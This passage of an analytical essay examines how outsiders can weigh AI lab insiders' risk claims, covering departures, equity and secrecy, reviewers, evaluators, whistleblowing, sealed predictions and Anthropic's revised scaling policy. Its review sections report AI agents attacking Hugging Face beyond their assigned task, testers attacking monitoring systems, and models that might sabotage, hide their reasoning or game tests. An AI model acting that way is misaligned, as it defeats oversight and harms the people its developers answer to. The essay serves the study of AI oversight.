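His account still leaves several explanations open. He left partly because of his doubts, so we would expect him to keep doubting. During the three months he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, who could have influenced him just as his old colleagues had. He also saw new evidence when OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh took this as an act of good faith, though he admits that OpenAI may also expect to gain if the industry uses those figures to set its pace. Finally, confessing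 to a bias is easier once the confession supports the decision to leave, and Richard Ngo's recollections of OpenAI have the same problem.

### The leavers nobody hears from

Alarmed people are more likely to leave, so leavers will look more alarmed than their colleagues even if working at a lab changes nobody's mind. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom 10 are alarmed. Half of the alarmed ones leave, and so does a tenth of the other 90. That makes 14 leavers, 5 of whom are alarmed. Alarmed researchers make up 36% of the leavers, compared with 10% of the original group and about 6% of the 86 who stay.

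Publicity then exaggerates the difference. If four of the five alarmed leavers speak publicly and only one of the nine others does, 80% of those who speak publicly are alarmed. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views when Mills wrote about it. A farewell post from someone who thinks the lab is doing well and wants to spend more time with their children would not get that many.

OpenAI lost at least 14 senior people in 2026, according to Infobae, including heads of operations, safety, ethics and product. Only a few of them have become known for warnings. The rest may be content, discreet or bound by contract, and we can't tell which from their silence. Lists of people who left over concerns can also include some who haven't voiced any. For example, Entrepreneur's account of the February resignations mentions two co-founders of the AI company xAI who quit within a day of each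 other, but includes no warning from either.

Outsiders also don't know what proportion of alarmed staff leave. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of highly paid researchers who stay at OpenAI and other companies and repeatedly clash with their executives in public. If most alarmed staff behave like this, those who leave may be unusual in ways other than their alarm, such as having savings or a low tolerance for frustration. Few people leave Anthropic at all. That could mean they have confidence in the company, but before a share sale it could equally mean they are waiting to become rich.

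### Shares and non-disparagement agreements

A person who keeps her shares after leaving still has a financial interest in the company. This makes capture more likely to look like legitimate updating in the test, since a leaver with most of her wealth in the company still has a reason to stay calm. When a shareholder does sound the alarm, her shares make her more credible, at least if the alarm would lower their price.

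This now matters a great deal at Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81 billion. Nearly all of its 5,300 employees are millionaires as a result, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. The sale also makes the timing of resignations harder to interpret. An employee who had doubts in 2025 may have waited until she could sell her shares, and if she resigns in 2027, outsiders may think something that year changed her mind.

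Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused. He kept his shares in the end, but he couldn't have been sure of that when he decided. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI told current and former staff it would not cancel vested equity, regardless of what they had signed, and said it had changed its documents.

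American senators then asked whether OpenAI could still punish critics by excluding them from tender offers, in which staff of a private company can sell their shares for cash. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which didn't answer the question. A former employee who worried about being excluded would have had a reason not to criticise the company until she had sold her shares.

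Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that people who had signed them were free to disclose that. Those people have less protection if they criticize the company on other subjects, such as how managers treat staff.

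Non-disparagement agreements make leavers sound happier with the company than they are, so a leaver's silence from before the middle of 2024 is very weak evidence. The agreements have less effect on what leavers say about the technology, because someone who has promised not to criticise OpenAI can still say that AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone. When a contract might explain a leaver's tact, an outsider should ask about the risk from AI rather than about the company.

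### Confidentiality

People who leave also have to keep their former employer's secrets. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. The three say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, and they believe it fired them for their safety advocacy. OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising concerns.

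Confidentiality skews the public record towards complaints about conduct and away from technical evidence about risk. Someone who was frightened by a secret model design can't describe it, unless she uses one of the legal channels for disclosure, but she can usually say that the managers were in a hurry. Someone who was reassured by a result that the company wants to keep secret can't cite it either, so outsiders may mistake her well-founded optimism for loyalty.

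The three researchers were fired, so the usual reason for expecting people who leave to be alarmed doesn't apply to them. Outsiders can also compare what they say now with what they said while employed. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces posts from before the firings in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% and Korbak said he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. If their estimates of the risk now rise sharply, the cause could be resentment, evidence they saw at OpenAI, or no longer being around their colleagues there.

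### New surroundings and old knowledge

Most leavers join another group with opinions of its own. Joe Benton, for example, went from Anthropic to METR. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes him saying, soon after he quit, that there is no way to oversee models "at the scale at which we're training them". Others can examine that claim on its merits. But if his overall estimate of the risk rises over the next two years, the cause could be losing Anthropic's influence or gaining METR's. By Little's account of motivated belief, both would push his estimate in the same direction. The test then exaggerates how much capture there was at the lab. People who leave to work on hospital software or to raise children are better evidence, because they lose the lab's influence without joining its critics.

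Inside knowledge also becomes less useful over time. Shlegeris estimates that most of what Kokotajlo knew when he left OpenAI in April 2024 was public by that summer, so Kokotajlo's estimate of the probability of catastrophe has since deserved about as much weight as any other well-informed outsider's. Knowledge of how managers behave stays useful longer, but only while the same managers are there, and OpenAI has replaced many of them.

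A leaver who relaxed for good reasons may also become worried again for good reasons, because of new public events. In a year as bad as 2026, perhaps 50% of the people who had good evidence and 70% of the captured ones would be worried again after leaving. Renewed worry would then raise the chance that a leaver had been captured from 50% to only 58%, compared with 75% in the quieter year. Outsiders should compare leavers with people who stayed, over the same months, because the same events affected both groups.

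### Following everyone who joins

A better study would recruit everybody who joins a lab's safety team in a given period and ask them the same questions before they start, every year while they work there, and for several years after they leave. It would include people who stay, people who leave quietly, and applicants whom the lab narrowly rejected. The table shows invented average estimates of the risk for a case where the first group of leavers resigned just after the second survey.

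| Group | Before the hiring decision | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined and stayed | 25% | 15% | 18% |
| Joined and left after two years | 25% | 15% | 24% |
| Narrowly rejected | 25% | 23% | 27% |

Public events in the third year raised the odds by about 24% both for people who stayed and for those the lab rejected. The leavers' odds rose by 79%, so leaving raised them by a further 44%. On a log-odds scale, about 70% of the gap between the leavers and the rejected applicants closed within a year. If private evidence had caused the gap, either the leavers should have remained less worried or the evidence should have become public and made everyone else less worried. Neither happened, which points to capture or to the influence of the places the leavers went next.

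Selection alone can't explain this result, because the leavers and the stayers had the same average at both earlier surveys. In a real lab the averages would probably differ, because more worried people would leave more often. The study should then compare each leaver with a stayer who had given similar answers so far. The most useful leavers would be those who left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a partner's new job or an expired visa.

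The questions should cover the chance of catastrophe by a fixed date, how responsibly the employer behaves, and how responsibly its rivals behave. Zarkesh's change of mind would have appeared only in the answers about companies. Each person who leaves should also report which shares they still have, what they have signed and where they work now. An outside organisation would have to hold the answers, and the employment contract would have to promise that giving them, before or after leaving, doesn't break any agreement.

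The main obstacle is the small number of people who leave. If leavers' changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average for 14 leavers has a standard error of about 0.21, so the effect of leaving in the table, about 0.37, could be due to chance. One lab's safety team is too small for the study, so several labs would have to ask the same questions and wait years for enough people to leave.

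Until someone makes this comparison, an outsider can at least ask a former employee when she changed her mind. If she became alarmed while she still worked at the lab, she was probably responding to something she saw there, and she may be able to say what kind of thing it was. If she became alarmed only after she left, she should be able to name a later event or an argument she hadn't heard before. If she can't, the job was probably keeping her calm.

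## Check reasons that insiders cannot publish

If an insider's reasons for changing her mind are secret, outsiders learn little by asking her about them. Someone else can sometimes examine the reasons on their behalf, so outsiders don't always have to choose between taking her word and ignoring her. Whether this works depends on why she can't publish the reasons.

| Why she can't say | Example | Can a third party get round it? |
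|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | How much more computing power went into the newest model | Usually, if the reviewer promises confidentiality and doesn't work for a rival |
| Security | A hole in the system that monitors the company's AI agents | Usually, if few people read the details |
| Dangerous details | How a model helped testers plan a pathogen | Sometimes, if the reviewer has the expertise and can store the material safely |
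| Contract | A customer's data, or a general promise of confidentiality | Only if the company consents or a law overrides the contract |
| Hard to put into words | A feel for when a model is gaming a test | Partly, by working beside her or scoring her predictions |

Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. When the AI safety company Conjecture published its secrecy policy, it calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 90% each, it is 4%. A company might therefore reasonably show a dangerous result to two reviewers but not to twenty. When a METR tester attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems from the inside, the full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of the tester's colleagues saw even a redacted version (METR, 2026).

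Contracts mostly enforce the other reasons for secrecy, and the employer can waive these contracts. When an insider says "my contract forbids it", outsiders at least know to ask the employer for a waiver. Permission doesn't help when the knowledge is hard to put into words. For example, a researcher who has read thousands of transcripts may sense that a model is cheating before she can say how she knows.

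### What unverifiable advice is worth

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes how much people can learn from an adviser with a stake in the outcome when they can't check the adviser's claims. Suppose an AI model's danger falls on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The insider knows the level, and the outsider wants to estimate it correctly. The insider wants the estimate to be 10 points too low, because she wants people to be careful, but slightly less careful than the truth would make them.

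Suppose an insider wants an outsider's estimate of the danger, on a scale from 0 to 100, to be 10 points below the true level. She can't credibly report an exact number. If the outsider believed her, she would subtract 10, and if the outsider added 10 back, she would subtract 20. But she can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above. The outsider then estimates 35 or 85, the middle of each range. If the true level is 70, she would like an estimate of 60, which is 25 points from both. Below 70 she prefers 35 and above 70 she prefers 85, so she has no reason to lie about the range.

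An insider with a bias of 2 points could credibly distinguish five levels of danger, but with a bias of 25 points or more, nothing she said would be informative. A vague answer from an insider is therefore not necessarily evasive, and a precise p(doom) from somebody with a large stake may deserve no more trust than a vague one. To apply this, the outsider has to know the size of the bias, which is usually what people are arguing about.

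### When silence is bad news

Sometimes an insider can prove what she knows or keep quiet, but can't fake the proof. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explains why outsiders should then assume the worst if she keeps quiet. Suppose everyone knows that a lab has tested a model for serious flaws, and that any number from zero to four was equally likely. If outsiders took silence to mean two flaws, the average, a lab that found none or one would publish. Silence would then mean two, three or four flaws, with an average of three, so a lab that found two would publish as well. A lab that found three would then publish for the same reason. Only a lab that found four has nothing to gain by publishing, so outsiders should take silence to mean four.

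Real audiences are less suspicious than this. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people thought too well of players who kept quiet (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021).

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows how the inference fails when outsiders don't know whether there was anything to disclose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the same lab never ran the test, and that it couldn't prove this if so. Labs that found three or four flaws can now hide among those that never looked. Outsiders who hear nothing should estimate about 2.4 flaws, so a lab that found two still publishes, but a lab that found four looks much better than it is by staying silent. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows a similar effect when publishing itself harms the firm, as giving away a trade secret would.

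Most silence from AI labs is like Dye's case. Outsiders seldom know which tests a lab ran on its unreleased models, so they can't conclude much when it doesn't report the results. A third party could help a lot by confirming that a particular test exists, even if its result stays private.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't judge. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. All five apply to a dispute between an insider and an outside critic, but secrecy weakens some more than others.

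| Evidence | What to look for when the reasons are secret |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other | Whether the insider responds to the critic's actual objection or only says that she knows more |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether they formed their views separately, which colleagues at one lab rarely do |
| The judgement of people who assess experts | What a reviewer who has read the confidential evidence thinks of it |
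| Interests and biases | Shares and colleagues on one side, funders and reputation on the other |
| Track records | Earlier claims from secret evidence that later became checkable |

Goldman was wary of relying on how many people agree. A hundred followers who repeat whatever a guru tells them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. He was more hopeful about track records, because a claim that a novice can't assess today may become one that anybody can check. For example, a novice who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens. Goldman also noted that an expert who argues smoothly may just be good at arguing, a problem that gets worse when one side can't show its evidence.

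### A reviewer who reads the confidential version

The simplest method is for a company to write down its reasons and let a trusted outsider read the unredacted text, and METR has gone furthest with it. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging its work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe.

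METR's reviewers read the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. They sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, then followed up in writing and in interviews. One question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers.

Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess the redactions on four points: their scope, the stated reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they mattered to any disagreement. METR found them small and reasonable. They covered, for example, how Anthropic filters training data. The only ones that affected METR's assessment concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models. METR recommended a public summary of that material, and Anthropic added one.

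METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning "instinctually" towards bad ends without writing it down, so the company's tests might miss it. This slightly reduced METR's confidence. METR's conclusion was much more informative than "trust us", because outsiders learned which part of the argument was weak and that the hidden text didn't fix the weakness.

A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion but find the evidence given for it inadequate. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, partly because of its own later tests, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material behind its opinion, including five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen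 questions. An insider who had relied on the original report would have reached the right conclusion on insufficient evidence, and an outsider who checked only the conclusion would have missed this.

The method has two weak points. The company chooses what to argue, so a danger nobody there thought of may never reach the reviewer. Reviews also arrive late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report on 20 October and 5 November. Shlegeris thinks inside information reaches outsiders after about the same delay.

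### Outside investigators and the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

The parties agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope. OpenAI supplied the data and the researchers analysed it. OpenAI reviewed the draft and could redact anything that wasn't public, apart from the broad scope and terms.

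The researchers checked whether the data were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

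They had no time to read everything, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, although copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty, so they had to paraphrase the rest.

METR did not see OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) before publication, and checking it was out of scope, so the two documents can't fully confirm each other. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model, which METR estimated accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI also covers the break-in to its own research infrastructure, most of which fell outside the period METR covered. OpenAI emphasises that the models were running "under reduced safeguards",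 while METR gives more attention to how the agents reasoned, including that they joined the attack knowing it was outside their assigned task.

One LessWrong commenter criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms, and called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. According to The Decoder, METR itself thinks a thorough investigation would need to run the models involved and search their training data. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the team couldn't run it, and the agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen during training.

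### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

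The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. Another person pointed out that information a lab regards as a trade secret can be exactly what someone needs to judge a model's risk.

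Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out the terms. Employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legal advice and model design. Anthropic can't veto publication, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

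Anthropic also has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity charity SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. An outsider who hears that "independent evaluators" have checked a model should therefore ask which tier they were in.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors get access only to what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms for Apollo, one of the assessors. A six-person Apollo team will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI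 formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

That last term makes silence informative again. Readers will know that Apollo asked a specific question and that OpenAI could have answered it, so they can treat a refusal as Milgrom would. They would learn less if OpenAI could refuse in secret.

### Regulators and whistleblowers

Reviewers work by invitation, but California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report certain information to the state. They must send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false statements about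 catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Developers can therefore be penalized for false statements that would carry no penalty in Crawford and Sobel's model.

A fixed schedule helps with Dye's problem, because the state knows that a summary should exist. But the office receives a summary rather than the evidence, and it may not have staff who could spot what a company left out. The definition of an incident is also narrow. When nobody is hurt, a model's evasion of its developer's controls counts only if the model used deception outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will have to rely on anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027.

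SB 53 also protects some employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not have covered Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic.

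In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for broader whistleblower protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to allow criticism about risk, support a culture of open criticism, set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Six signed anonymously.

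Fear can keep insiders from using a channel that formally exists. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

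Whistleblowing also doesn't help an insider who has reasons she can't publish for thinking the danger is smaller than people believe. No law provides a confidential way to report this to the attorney general. If her reasons are sound, she needs a reviewer to confirm them, or she has to wait for events to prove her right.

### Sealed predictions

An insider can prove later that she knew something without revealing it now. She writes down a prediction based on her secret evidence, adds a long random string, and runs both through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 64-character code. She posts the code publicly, and nobody can work backwards from it to the text. When the subject is no longer secret, she publishes the text and the string, and anyone can run the function again to check that the codes match.

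An insider who cannot publish her reasons might seal a prediction such as "Outside testers will report that our next public model hides its reasoning in fewer than 1% of runs." If most outsiders expected a much higher figure and the prediction comes true, they have some evidence that her private information was good.

The random string stops readers from guessing the prediction. If she sealed only "The risk is 8%", someone could hash all 101 whole percentages and find the match in less than a second. A dishonest forecaster could also seal every possible answer. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, so he could publish eight codes and later open only the one that proved correct. To prevent this, she should seal all her predictions in one numbered file and name a date when she will open it. A trusted outsider should hold a copy in case she doesn't open it.

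Sealing proves when she wrote something, but not why she believed it. Her employer may object to this, so she should agree on the date and subject with the company first. The method works best for predictions about models that will soon be public. It is little help with a claim that catastrophe is unlikely by 2050.

### Who checks the checker

Reviewers need access, and companies can withdraw it. METR wrote in its Hugging Face report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it had been aware of the danger of discouraging them from inviting investigators again. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Earlier, in June 2026, it published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post (METR, 2026).

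The effect on an outsider's estimate could be large. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's internal evidence is reassuring, and an independent reviewer would object 80% of the time when it isn't and 10% of the time when it is. The reviewer's approval should then raise the outsider's estimate to about 66%. If the reviewer withholds half of its objections to protect its access, its approval should raise the estimate only to about 40%. In the earlier example, one optimistic insider who was as likely as not to be captured raised the estimate to 44%.

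An evaluator's financial ties to a lab also matter. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which makes it less dependent on any one lab. Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is less financially independent. Anthropic will pay for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a lab should hold such a role.

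Personal ties between evaluators and labs are harder to avoid than financial ones. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Joe Benton went to METR from Anthropic. These ties don't show bias, and in a field this small it would be difficult to find competent reviewers without them. But evaluators who spend months in a lab's offices, using its computers and eating lunch with its staff, are exposed to some of the same influences as employees. They could take the precautions that new employees should take, starting with writing down a dated estimate of the risk before their first day.

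Readers can judge a reviewer partly by whether it has ever rejected a client's argument, publishes its terms, and says what it couldn't check. METR has done all three. It also disclosed that an earlier draft of its 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the final version. METR attributes much of the reduction to corrections by Anthropic, but readers have to take its word that Anthropic didn't talk any reviewers out of valid concerns. To reduce this reliance on trust, a second reviewer with a different funder could read the same file, or a regulator, rather than the lab, could choose the reviewer.

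### What an insider can still publish

Even without a reviewer, an insider can do more than name the kind of secret evidence she has. She can say which way it moved her and by how much, and what would reverse her conclusion. The researcher who went from 30% to 8% might write:

"Unpublished tests of how two internal models behave when nothing signals that they are being monitored lowered my estimate from 30% to 18%. The rest of the change comes from published work, which I list below. I would go back to 30% if outside testers found that either model had detected the tests."

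A company can object even to this much. Conjecture's policy treats revealing that a lab uses a known technique as potentially dangerous if the technique makes AI more capable. She can then use a broader description, such as "tests of behaviour", and say that she is being vague because of a policy. Conjecture recommends that its own staff be open about this kind of vagueness.

Crawford and Sobel's argument applies to the insider's numbers because outsiders cannot check them. A reviewer could check them by reading the two sets of tests and estimating how far the results would move someone who started at 30%. If the reviewer ended at 25%, the insider would have to explain why her own number differs.

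The sentence about published work lets critics dispute the fall from 18% to 8%. A researcher who reached 8% partly through wishful thinking will have trouble filling in the list.

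## A worked case: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Most insiders publish too little for outsiders to apply more than one or two tests to them, but Holden Karnofsky has published a great deal. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He led the development of version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Karnofsky says he pushed for the change for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it. Many people who had relied on the commitment think Anthropic broke a promise.

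### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic (2023) presented the first version as a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time". The framework sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model became dangerous in a specified way, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to reach the matching level before going further. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

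The policy also had an escape clause, in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how the clause broadened. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, though it would then have to press the American government to act.

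| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards fall behind, unless a competitor has gone ahead without equivalent ones | Delay a very capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
| Stopping foreign states from stealing models | Anthropic's own requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
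| Automated AI research | Extra duties once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher | Extra duties once a model can double the pace of AI progress |
| Publication | Reports on whether models had reached a threshold and whether safeguards were adequate | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too, and a public list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. The change weakened what it had promised to do later.

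A company's commitments can serve the same purpose as a dated record written by someone joining a lab, because they state in advance what the company will do if something happens. But unlike the person joining, the company can edit its record before the event happens, so outsiders should compare the dates of the edits with the dates when each promise would have become burdensome.

- Evan Hubinger, defending the first version, cited a commitment to work out by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3 what would halt it after that. Anthropic dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance in March 2025, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May.
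- On 14 May 2025, days before that activation, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop.
- On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

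Anthropic gave a reason for each edit, and a company probably does learn most about a requirement just before it has to meet it. But the edits would have come at the same times if Anthropic had been loosening whichever requirements were about to become burdensome. One piece of evidence against this second explanation is that in May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even though it couldn't tell whether its model had crossed the biological weapons threshold.

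### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky published his own explanation on the day of the change. He thinks a public goal pushes a company to improve when it is ambitious but achievable. The old policy did this for protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. That work needed many teams to cooperate, and he believes Anthropic would not have done it as well without something like the RSP.

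Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection from state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet these later requirements in time except by pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic's official announcement (2026) makes the same point, citing a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security "currently not possible".

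He doesn't think Anthropic should pause alone. Some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity, and the public might see it as a false alarm, because a company can lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. He calls this the grey zone. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

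His last reason is that the old policy made it harder to assess risks honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He expects risk assessments to be more candid under Version 3.0, which attaches lighter consequences to bad news.

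### His interests

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company, and the marriage gives him a large financial stake in it. In July 2025 he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he was "not exactly a neutral party". He added that a non-profit's main advantage is its neutrality, which he couldn't offer, so he would face most of the drawbacks of working at Anthropic wherever he worked.

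One commenter on his explanation was astonished that people had written long replies without mentioning that he stood to become a billionaire by marriage. That fact matters, but the replies were more useful for judging whether the policy is good.

### What the tests show

Karnofsky's case depends very little on inside information. Outsiders can judge whether rivals would slow down, whether governments were likely to act and whether anyone can keep state hackers out. They can't check how much internal pressure there was on risk assessments, or whether staff will take the new goals as seriously as the old commitments. His account of the pressure is credible because it embarrasses his employer, and Anthropic's public note about Opus 4.6 shows that the judgement had become close and subjective. His hopes for the new goals deserve less trust because they suit Anthropic.

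Karnofsky's earlier record goes back to 2023, when he worked with METR to develop the idea of such policies. METR's first post on them already described an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, wrote that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments to him he described as clear, reasonable and consistent over time.

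Another commenter disputed the exception, pointing out that Karnofsky's report on if-then commitments, written before he joined Anthropic, had defined them as including a delay, if needed, until the safeguards were ready. Karnofsky replied by citing a later passage, which suggested that companies could stop complying if a less careful competitor was close to overtaking them. The report contains both passages, so someone who read only the definition would have expected a pause without knowing how a company could avoid one.

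Some of his other views did shift. He says he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had expected, and that he used to expect more from tests of dangerous capabilities and from politicians. He would now tone down the language in METR's post that asked a company using the escape clause to declare that its scaling was no longer safe and that the catastrophic risk was immediate. A few years earlier, he had also been unsure whether a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. By July 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, though he added that this might not last. That is a judgement about how Anthropic's managers behave, and his wife is one of them.

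The dates don't help much. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a month after he joined full-time, which looks quick. But he had been advising Anthropic on the RSP since about the autumn of 2024. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reproduces replies to critics from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who says staff were already discussing something similar in January 2025. Karnofsky was also married to a founder of the company well before he helped to design these policies. His consistency is evidence that the job didn't change his mind about pausing unilaterally, but it can't show what he would have thought without the marriage.

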